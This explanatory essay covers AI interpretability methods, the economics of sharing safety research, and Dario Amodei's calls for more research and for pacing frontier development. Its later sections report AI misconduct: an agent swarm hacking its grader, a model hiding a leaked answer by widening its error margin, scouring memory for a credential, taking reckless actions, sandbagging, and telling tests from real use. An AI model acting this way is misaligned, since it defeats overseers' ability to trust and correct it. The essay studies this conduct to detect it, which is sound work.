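# Pooling Effort on AI Interpretability: Shared Research, Rival Developers and the Collective-Goods Problem

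## What is interpretability research, and when is knowledge a shared good?

AI interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. Researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal representations (how it encodes a concept such as "Texas") and its computations (how one concept leads to another, and then to an answer). They work at several of the large AI companies, at startups and nonprofits, and in universities, and some work alone. The companies compete, and since 2025 the head of one of them has publicly urged the others to do more of this work. Whether pooling the effort makes sense depends partly on what the research consists of, and partly on an older question from economics about what kind of good knowledge is once somebody has it.

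### Why a trained model is opaque

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when a program does something, some line accounts for it. To make a language model, developers choose an architecture, a body of text and a training procedure, which then automatically adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts text well. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the Claude developer Anthropic, borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built". Their developers can print out every number and still not know why the model produced one word rather than another.

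Most neurons, the single units of a network, respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition. The network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a combination of many neurons, and the combinations overlap. Many combinations can fit because, although a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The overlaps cause some interference, which matters little as long as few concepts are active at once.

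So researchers look for the combinations. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a recognisable concept. (Agreement doesn't go much further than that. Bereska and Gavves define a feature as a unit that nobody can break down into simpler independent ones, and allow that some features may match no human concept at all.) The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to split a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general form. Take the list of numbers *h* that represents the model's activity at one point. The small network computes

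*z* = *f*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*h*′ = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

where *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are numbers it learns and *f* keeps every entry of *z* at zero or above. The list *z* is much longer than *h*, often 32 times as long or more, and each entry in it is one feature. Training pushes *h*′ towards *h*, so that *z* loses little information, while holding most entries of *z* at zero. A person, or another language model, then labels each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

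Researchers use transcoders to study how a model gets from one feature to the next, which a catalogue of features doesn't explain. A transcoder has the same two equations as a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing its own input, it predicts the output of one part of the model from that part's input. It can therefore stand in for that part, using sparse features that people can follow. With transcoders in place, researchers can calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones on a given prompt. They draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as points and influences as arrows. A circuit is the portion of a model's computation that matters for a particular output.

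### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". It could have reasoned in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or memorised a similar sentence from its training data. The attribution graph showed the two steps, alongside some shortcut reasoning. "Dallas" features raised the activity of "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to raise the activity of features that promote the word "Austin".

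But the graph describes the stand-in, so the team tested the real model by changing its features directly. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, which push the model towards naming a capital, it finished the sentence with something that wasn't one. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which is hard to explain if it had only memorised the sentence.

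This result is about as clean as any in the field. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying on roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. The transcoder never matches the model exactly, so every graph also contains error nodes, which represent the mismatch and which nobody can interpret. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode point out in a joint post that a graph traces only a single run. It can show how the model reached Austin from this prompt, but not directly how the model stores facts about states in general.

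Other groups have since found similar steps in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the research lab Transluce and Stanford, traces plain neurons, without transcoders, in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that anyone can download. From 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer, the team picked 23 with informative descriptions, and these fell into six groups that matched the ones in Claude. Turning a group up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six. This complicates the story about superposition, since single neurons seem more usable than most of the field had assumed. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) follows the same prompt through Google's small Gemma-2 2B by tracking attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. There, the decisive component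 picks out geographic associations of "Dallas". Both the model and the method differ from Anthropic's, so it is unclear which accounts for the different description.

The labels were long a weakness because people wrote them by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the labelling and tested it on the capitals task. It scored each label by how well a second model could predict a group's actual behaviour from the label alone. The automatic labels did as well as human ones at describing what activates a group, and better at describing how the group affects the answer, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65.

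### Who can look inside

All of these methods require access to the model's weights. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on records of the model's internal activity over a large body of text. They draw a graph by computing influences backwards through the network, and test it by altering the activity in the middle of a run. A customer who uses the model through a chat window or a paid interface can do none of this, because they can only send and receive text.

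Anyone can download and inspect the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, while those of a closed model stay with its developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compared eight developers in November 2025. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had made public the weights of frontier models, those at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had done so only for less capable models. The entry for Anthropic mentions no public weights, only the employee-level access that the company gave an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in 2024. Outsiders can therefore study the internals of small open models as thoroughly as they like, but mostly cannot do the same with the closed models that the largest companies sell. This limits what they can learn, since the behaviours that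 appear in small models are often less interesting than those in Haiku, according to the joint post.

A developer can also give chosen outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing, employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations, including the interpretability company Goodfire, that will work in a secure on-site environment within an agreed scope. How employee-like this access is remains in dispute. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

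### Rivalry and exclusion

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival, meaning one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable, meaning the holder can shut others out. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues set out the four combinations in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. An oil reserve is a private good because it is both rival and excludable. Ocean fish stocks are a common good because they are rival but open to anyone with a boat. A satellite network is a club good because its operator can refuse access, but serving one more user does not worsen service for the rest. A stable climate is a public good because it is neither rival nor excludable.

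Knowledge is never rival in this sense. When Transluce used Anthropic's ideas, Anthropic still had them. But some knowledge is harder for other people to get than other knowledge, and its holder usually has some control over that.

| Item | Does use leave less for others? | Can the holder shut others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published paper, free to read | No | No | Public |
| An open-source library | No | No | Public |
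| An unpublished detection method | No | Yes, by keeping it secret | Private in effect |
| A tool that runs only on one company's closed model | No | Yes, by keeping the weights | Private in effect |

A research paper is a public good if anyone can read it for free. Blomquist and colleagues class academic journals as club goods, presumably because of subscriptions. Putting a published method to use also takes code. When Hanna and colleagues began work on circuit-tracer, Anthropic had already described its tracing method in print, but nobody had released code for it. They wrote code for models of up to 14 billion parameters and gave it away. That code is a public good, but the processor it runs on is a private good, which is part of the reason shared tools need someone to host and pay for them.

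Suppose a company discovers a pattern of internal activity that reliably shows when a model is fabricating data, and keeps it secret. Every developer could use the method at once, so it is still non-rival, and a strict economist would call this a club with a single member. But the company's lead over its competitors is rival, because it disappears once they have the method too. For practical purposes, then, secrecy has turned a public good into a private one. Amodei openly acknowledged wanting such a lead when he wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially for a "unique advantage", and that competitors who disliked the idea should invest more themselves. If the company instead shared its method with three rivals, on condition that none of them passed it on, the method would become a club good. Four developers could use it without using it up, while a fifth, or a university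 laboratory, would not have access.

Publication doesn't always end the exclusion. For the Dallas work, Anthropic trained a transcoder with 30 million features to fit only Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even if the company published every number in it, outsiders would gain little, because the transcoder takes in activity from a model whose internals they cannot read. Methods are easier to share than trained tools. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents a newer way of reading unspoken steps. When Claude is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a pattern for "spider" appears inside it, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Anthropic released code for the method, and anyone can try it on open-weight models through the public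 website Neuronpedia, but only Anthropic decides who can try it on Claude.

Spillover is the part of a research result's value that goes to parties who did not pay for it. Anthropic's tracing method produced a lot of spillover. EleutherAI wrote its own library, and Goodfire built a version for internal use. By the time of the joint post, people had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, where any visitor can use *Circuit Tracer* to explore the Dallas prompt, run on Gemma. Anthropic may also benefit from others' work. If plain neurons work as well as Arora and colleagues found, Anthropic could avoid the cost of training some transcoders.

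A company's safety research can benefit others even if it is kept completely secret. When a private method catches a dangerous flaw before release, everyone whom the flaw would have harmed is better off, including people who have never heard of the method. This shared benefit raises the worry of free riding, which means benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to provide it. Blomquist and colleagues argue that a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so companies left to themselves may do too little. A related problem is crowding out, where one party contributes less because another has contributed more. Neither is inevitable. Blomquist and colleagues also cite the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", an actor with enough at stake to supply a public good whatever the others do. They have powerful states in mind,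 but a very large AI company might fit the description.

One unwelcome kind of spillover is capability spillover, the use of safety research to make models more powerful. Where it is likely, a developer has a reason other than profit to withhold results.

### What rivals might agree on

People who call for cooperation between AI developers can mean different things. Pooling research means contributing findings, tools or staff time for common use, as the five organisations behind the joint post did. Such a contribution keeps its value even if nobody else contributes in return, because published code remains available.

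Setting common standards means agreeing on what every developer must do, such as which tests to run before a release or which facts to disclose. Amodei's essay supports a legal duty to disclose safety practices, including how a company uses interpretability, but opposes making the tests themselves compulsory while nobody knows what a law should require. Standards can also be voluntary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling commitments under a "White House Accord". Mowshowitz finds this plausible but argues that the assessments fall short of Altman's own pledge. Standards are useful only to the extent that developers comply with them, so someone has to check compliance.

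Limiting the pace of development means holding back training or release, which a developer could refuse to do even if it published all its interpretability tools. This is where a company depends most on what its rivals do, since one that slows down alone loses ground. Amodei's essay recommends holding a competitor back, through export controls on chips to China, rather than an agreement to slow down. The aim is to give democratic countries a lead of perhaps a year or two, part of which they could use to get interpretability to work.

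## Who has called for a common effort, and what did they ask for?

Amodei's remarks on export controls come near the end of an essay that is mainly about research. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which appeared in April 2025, Amodei reasons in five steps:

1. Many risks of AI come from its opacity, since developers cannot rule out behaviour that they have no way to predict.
2. Recent advances make a reliable diagnostic, which he calls an "MRI for AI", likely within 5 to 10 years.
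3. AI with the combined ability of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.
4. Interpretability is therefore in a race with the models' growing intelligence, and the work has to speed up.
5. It is likelier to succeed if the whole scientific community takes part.

### The case for speeding up

One of Amodei's main examples of a risk from opacity is deception. Training might produce a model that deceives people, and its behaviour would be poor evidence because a deceptive model would try to look honest. He compares testing for deception by talking to the model to asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists. Opacity also makes misuse harder to prevent. People keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, and developers learn of each one only when somebody finds it. Finally, opacity rules out AI for some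 work, such as mortgage decisions that lenders are legally required to explain.

A reader on an AI safety forum disputed Amodei's claim that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world use. The reader pointed to "Sydney", an early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and to newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI that cheated on tasks and lied to users. Amodei had acknowledged the cheating in a footnote to the essay, but considered it "more degenerate than it is dangerous". He thought the models lacked a general tendency to deceive in order to gain power. The distinction is fair, but it meant that his case for the risk he considered gravest rested on theory, as he more or less admitted.

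Amodei bases his forecast of 5 to 10 years on the features and circuits researchers had recently learned to find, and on an exercise at Anthropic. One team planted a flaw in a model, and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The same forum reader replied that the tools had shown no obvious advantage over other methods in that exercise, and that simpler, less resource-intensive techniques were outperforming sparse autoencoders. This doesn't contradict Amodei, who had said only that the exercise gave his staff practical experience. It does mean that he was extrapolating from the speed of the field, not from a diagnostic that had already outperformed the alternatives.

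Another reader objected that the essay treats interpretability as an aid to current alignment methods, which the reader expects to fail on the goal-driven agents that companies plan to build. Amodei's footnotes contain a partial answer. He wants developers to keep interpretability out of training and use it like a hidden exam. If they trained a model until its internal readings looked good, the readings would no longer be independent evidence. Such an exam could reveal the failure of any alignment method, although it would not fix the method.

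The dates for powerful AI, which also struck the first reader as aggressive, look less so now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

His estimate of five to ten years, made in April 2025, would put the diagnostic between 2030 and 2035. If the powerful systems come as early as he fears, that is at least three years after them. The lead of a year or two that he hopes to get from export controls would be too short to make up the difference, so the research itself has to go faster. Anthropic set itself the nearer target of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is presumably a lower bar than the full brain scan he describes elsewhere in the essay.

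### What he asked for, and a warning to competitors

Amodei "strongly" encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which already had interpretability teams, to put more resources into them. He also asked academics and independent researchers to join in, arguing that the work resembles basic science and that much of it doesn't need a huge computing budget. (In a footnote he complains of cultural resistance in universities, and of reports that a leading machine-learning conference rejected a popular workshop on the subject for reasons that seemed like a pretext.) He thought neuroscientists were especially well placed to switch fields, because data are far easier to collect from an artificial network than from a brain, and some of the findings might apply to biology. He wanted governments to provide the disclosure rules and export controls, but no heavier regulation.

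He asked the other companies to spend more, but he did not ask them to publish what they found or to work with Anthropic. The closest he came to calling for pooling was his remark that disclosure rules would let companies learn from one another.

Most of the essay appeals to a benefit that everybody shares, but his warning that Anthropic would seek a "unique advantage", especially in industries that pay extra for explanations, appeals to rivals' fear of falling behind. If Anthropic could sell a bank a model that explains why it turned down a mortgage application, the advantage would last only while Anthropic kept the method secret. Meanwhile, OpenAI would have to pay its own researchers to rediscover it. Spending on interpretability would rise, but some of it would go to repeating work Anthropic had already done.

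Companies can follow both appeals, but not for the same piece of research. They can publish general methods and compete over the products they build with them, which is roughly how Anthropic handled its tracing method. The warning makes sense as a way to get more interpretability research done, but it probably makes companies less willing to share that research.

Forum readers saw a different problem in the same passage. One took it as a hint that interpretability would help make models more capable, and another accused Amodei of presenting a capability advantage as a safety measure. In his example, a model that can explain a mortgage decision is easier to sell to a bank, but not necessarily more capable. Sales fund the next model, however, so the worry about racing still applies, though less strongly.

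### From more research to more time

In April 2025 Amodei did not regard a slowdown as a serious option. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote, and in a footnote he compared fighting the market to stopping a freight train with a toe. Several forum readers complained that he had dismissed a pause without arguing against it, and that the conclusion suited his company. The footnote does give a reason, the enormous economic value of AI, but only in half a sentence. Another reader pointed out that Amodei had implicitly allowed for a short slowdown, since using up a lead over China to finish the safety work would amount to one. Amodei also wrote that truly compelling evidence of danger could change his mind, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of it.

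By *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei saw interpretability as one of four defences against AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, along with better training, monitoring with public disclosure of problems, and coordination across industry and society. He now argued that even if good companies shared all their findings, the worst ones would still endanger everybody, so legislation was the only solution. He did not expect it to come quickly. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

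In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In the passage that the blogger Manton Reece (2026) quoted, they said that industry, government and society might need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

Amodei took up their phrase in September. Two things had convinced him, and neither, as he tells it, came from looking inside a model. One was the acceleration of that summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that was scoring their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Amodei therefore proposed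 three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who verify that it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and he asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

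Amodei asked for work on interpretability in 2025, but by late 2026 it was one of four reasons he gave for wanting more time. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, lists the four areas Amodei expects to benefit: operational excellence (such as better monitoring and cleaner training data), alignment, interpretability, and testing. Amodei explains the change partly by the models themselves. He writes that extra time would have been little use in 2023, because studying the alignment of those models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models worth studying and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

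The new request also requires more cooperation from competitors. OpenAI could have doubled its interpretability team in 2025 without consulting Anthropic, but it can't agree on a common speed limit alone. Amodei wants a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies can talk. The first reactions were friendly. Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026) quotes Altman, who agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) said in its headline that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

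Others have made related requests. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI called for international technical standards under American leadership on 21 September, and that two US senators, Banks and Schiff, had backed a bill in July to let AI companies share information about threats. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. All of these concern standards or the exchange of warnings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a January 2025 paper, is a closer parallel for a joint statement about interpretability research itself, since academics and company researchers together listed what the field had yet to solve.

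In November Amodei turned to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and the pacing of frontier development. The essay mentions looking inside models only in a clause, as one of the things that determine whether people lose control of them. He also announced two voluntary steps. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model first learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research into more capable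 ones.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how long such measures would delay the point at which AI can fully automate AI research. The law that Amodei has in mind would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. If it took effect in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, the median forecast is a delay of about two months. Anthropic's 14-day version, kept up throughout, would give about two weeks, and the six-week postponement of pretraining only two or three days, since other research continues in the meantime. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they measure delay in capabilities, not how much safety work people could do in that time. They are still far short of the year or two that Amodei wants. Lifland thinks many years are necessary,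 which is longer than the American lead over China, so he would start with a pause and an attempt at an international deal.

### Who should set the terms

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei means what he writes and that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to Amodei being the one to make the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks the proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf's newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI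 Frontier*, call the antitrust exemption "a ruse".

Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but banks admit supervisors because governments require them to, under threat of heavy fines. Without that requirement, Karpf expects the evaluators to start favouring the company. If they earn a fifth of what the company's engineers earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He is reminded of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

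This criticism is partly unfair to the September essay, which did ask governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. The November proposals go further. In the passages Lifland quotes, Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a government power to block releases and even internal training runs. This is far from industry self-regulation, and it would bind Anthropic too.

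The suspicion that a leading company will draft rules to suit itself is harder to dismiss. By October, a draft bill of Anthropic's had leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states are free to exceed, a position that Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorsed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Karpf had predicted that the proposals would change, and this one seems to have become stricter after public criticism. That is some evidence that outsiders can influence the terms even when the leading company writes the first draft.

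His objection is much weaker against the request of April 2025. Whoever drafts a speed limit can write it to favour their own company, but if OpenAI hires more interpretability researchers, their findings don't depend on who suggested hiring them. Anthropic also has an interest, since it invests in interpretability startups and would gain from a larger field. But a competitor that doubts one of Anthropic's published methods can try the method on its own models before relying on it.

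## Does interpretability deserve more effort, and has it received it?

Amodei's April 2025 request for more interpretability research makes sense only if looking inside models reveals problems that developers would otherwise miss. Researchers have tested this by planting flaws in models for colleagues to find, and by examining new models before release.

### Flaws that researchers planted

The exercise that encouraged Amodei was an auditing game, in which teams at Anthropic searched a model for a planted flaw. In a February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic added that the model they searched was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and that the people who planted the flaw had gone to great lengths to make it hard to find. The investigators still found it and traced its cause, and Amodei reported that interpretability tools helped some of them do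 so.

But they had other methods too, so the game doesn't show that they needed those tools. Anthropic's later exercises strengthen the doubt.

| Models with a planted flaw | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, with a tendency that was hard to discover | Human investigators | Found the tendency and its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, under instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways | An automated behavioural audit, with no human help | Found 7 of the 10 |
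| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4, subtly misaligned by realistic training | An automated behavioural audit, then a brief human review | The audit rated all four worse than normal versions; the review found serious deception in all four |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that sabotaged Anthropic without training to hide it, plus two harmless ones | One person and an auditing agent | Identified all three and flagged neither harmless one |

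A behavioural audit puts a model through many simulated situations and grades what it does, without needing to read the model's internals. It did well here. If a cheaper method like this catches most planted flaws, the case for spending much more on interpretability has to depend on the flaws it misses.

One of the three oddities that the Sonnet 3.5 audit missed was a model quietly underperforming at research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. All the models in these exercises were weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had not fully repeated the exercises on its most capable models, which it considers most likely to evade detection.

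### Flaws that nobody planted

Behavioural tests are least informative when the model can tell that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed among the main developments of the previous year that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The best evidence for interpretability in 2026 comes from a search for this kind of awareness. In April, Anthropic published a system card, a long document on a model's testing, for Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers used an activation verbaliser, a tool that describes the model's internal activity in ordinary language, just before each of the model's replies in simulated conversations. After removing the conversations that mentioned testing, they found no sign in 83.0% of the remaining turns that the model thought it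 was being tested. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% did show such awareness, though in most of these the model never mentioned it. For instance, when one simulated user asked for help buying weapons-grade uranium, the model refused and wrote about nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser described the exchange as a safety evaluation. In transcripts of real work inside Anthropic, the tool found unspoken awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns.

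A model that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested is dangerous, so the researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested or watched and ran the tests again. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it, while deception barely rose. Even with the patterns suppressed, this early version of Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any suppression. The result is fairly reassuring, and the researchers could not have obtained it by reading transcripts.

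The exact percentages are less reliable. The researchers built a second detector for test awareness, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so a different tool might have given a figure far from 7.6%.

Anthropic also monitored the model's internals during training, on a larger scale than it had before. The team chose sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on a task's scoring. It regularly sampled transcripts and flagged any in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Another model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting cases, such as the model merely reading about deception, and people reviewed the worst of the rest. In one of these, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for the files that would show how its work would be graded.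 The team fixed some training problems as a result. As Amodei's hidden-exam rule requires, it never trained the model on the features themselves.

An episode involving an early version of the model shows what examining its internals can add. The model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing something else, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared. The model submitted that answer without disclosing the leak, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, so the leak was probably an accident. Features for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. Since the model wrote out its reasoning about the margin of error, a careful reader could have caught the cover-up from the text alone. The features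 mainly helped in judging intent.

Other results in the same document are less favourable to the tools. In one session the model lacked a password-like credential it needed, so it searched the computer's memory for one. A feature that the researchers had labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time. When they amplified this feature, the model tended to stop and refuse rather than search harder. When they suppressed it, the searching also decreased, because the model went about the task in ordinary ways. The researchers think the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it. A developer can use such a feature as an alarm, but can't rely on its label to predict what amplifying or suppressing it will do.

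The team also struggled to explain why some bad behaviour had become more common during training. It had little success tracing the change to particular internal patterns, but in some cases it found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases, which requires no interpretability.

By June, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to please a user, and that its internals indicated it was aware these were transgressions. The finding is useful because it makes it less likely that the model simply failed to recognise the rule, but it doesn't stop the behaviour.

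### A retreat from full understanding

The most prominent doubts about interpretability research have come from people who do it. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team's main aim was no longer "ambitious reverse-engineering", the attempt to work out a model's mechanisms in full. The team would instead work on problems that stand directly in the way of AI going well, choosing those that suit its particular skills and measuring progress by experiment. An earlier update in the same series had reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on "downstream tasks", meaning practical uses rather than the discovery of features.

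For many practical jobs the obvious rival to a sparse autoencoder is a probe, a simple detector for one chosen concept. Anthropic's second detector for test awareness was a probe, and it shows how little the method needs. Take prompts that say "this is a test" and otherwise similar prompts that don't, and record the model's internal activity *h* on each. Then compute

*v* = (average *h* on the test prompts) − (average *h* on the other prompts)

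The list of numbers *v* gives the direction from ordinary situations towards tests. Researchers can check a new situation by multiplying each entry of its *h* by the matching entry of *v* and adding up the results. A high total suggests that the model classifies the situation as a test. This method doesn't require training a second network with millions of features.

A probe requires somebody to think of the concept first, whereas a sparse autoencoder can in principle find concepts that nobody was looking for, which is the best reason to use one. But Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview began with a list of concepts chosen in advance, and the team then added features it had noticed in individual transcripts. A team gives up the autoencoder's main advantage to the extent that it already knows what it is looking for. Anthropic and DeepMind also seem to have drawn different lessons, since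 Anthropic expanded its use of sparse autoencoders after DeepMind published its negative results.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a more general objection in 2025. He argued that mechanistic interpretability is misguided because large models are complex systems, like the weather, and nobody should expect to reduce their behaviour to a few understandable parts.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from the same year, replies to this kind of argument. Biologists have made sense of very complex systems by studying them at several levels, despite imperfect measurements. A researcher with a neural network can record every number in it and repeat any experiment. Goodfire had already found that the internal activity of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, reveals where a species belongs on the tree of life. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a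 commercial interest in optimism. The reply is good but limited. Perfect access makes a structure easier to find if it exists, but doesn't make it simple, and the essay acknowledges that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can eventually explain.

Hendrycks's objection applies to some parts of the field much more than others. Anthropic could tell that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested without knowing how the whole model works. Even if models are too complex to explain fully, detectors for particular problems may still be very valuable.

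Not everyone has become less ambitious. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an October article in MIT Technology Review, describes a 26,000-word blog post by Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had long been pessimistic about understanding neural networks in detail. Cammarata re-examined a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cats and cars and is the standard example of why single neurons are hard to interpret. He concluded that it detects a V shape that cats and cars share. On this view, the neuron has a single meaning that people had misread, and much of what looks disordered in neural networks may follow a similar logic.

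One researcher called the post a major moment in scientific history. Christopher Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Arora and colleagues' success with plain neurons in Llama gives Cammarata some support. But as Hilton's estimate suggests, even if he meant it loosely, a V-shaped explanation for one neuron in an old image model is far from an explanation of a current language model.

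There is a good case for more effort on interpretability, but for a narrower purpose than the brain scan Amodei had in mind. Tools that read a model's internals have proved useful in testing where behaviour is uninformative, particularly for detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. For ordinary flaws, a developer with a limited budget may do better to improve its behavioural audits first.

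### More papers, and a very expensive startup

In its 2025 essay, Goodfire guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. This is one company's estimate and probably leaves out many students, but it roughly shows the field's size. A field this small can grow quickly if a few companies and universities decide to expand it.

Submissions to interpretability's main workshop have grown. The *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* announcement described the event, held at a leading machine-learning conference, as the first academic workshop on the subject and offered $1,750 in prizes for the best papers. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, report that the 2024 workshop received 143 submissions. The second, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, received 320,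 and the third, at ICML in 2026, received 801.

Some of that growth came from low-quality submissions. The organisers rejected 59 papers before review because they had incomprehensible abstracts or invented references. They also ran every submission through software that detects AI-written text. Single-author papers, which tended to contain more AI-written text than average, rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Yet submissions still rose from about 130 to about 600 when all single-author papers are excluded. The best work also remained mostly human-written, at least in style. In over 90% of the papers the organisers chose as spotlights, the software flagged less than a quarter of the text.

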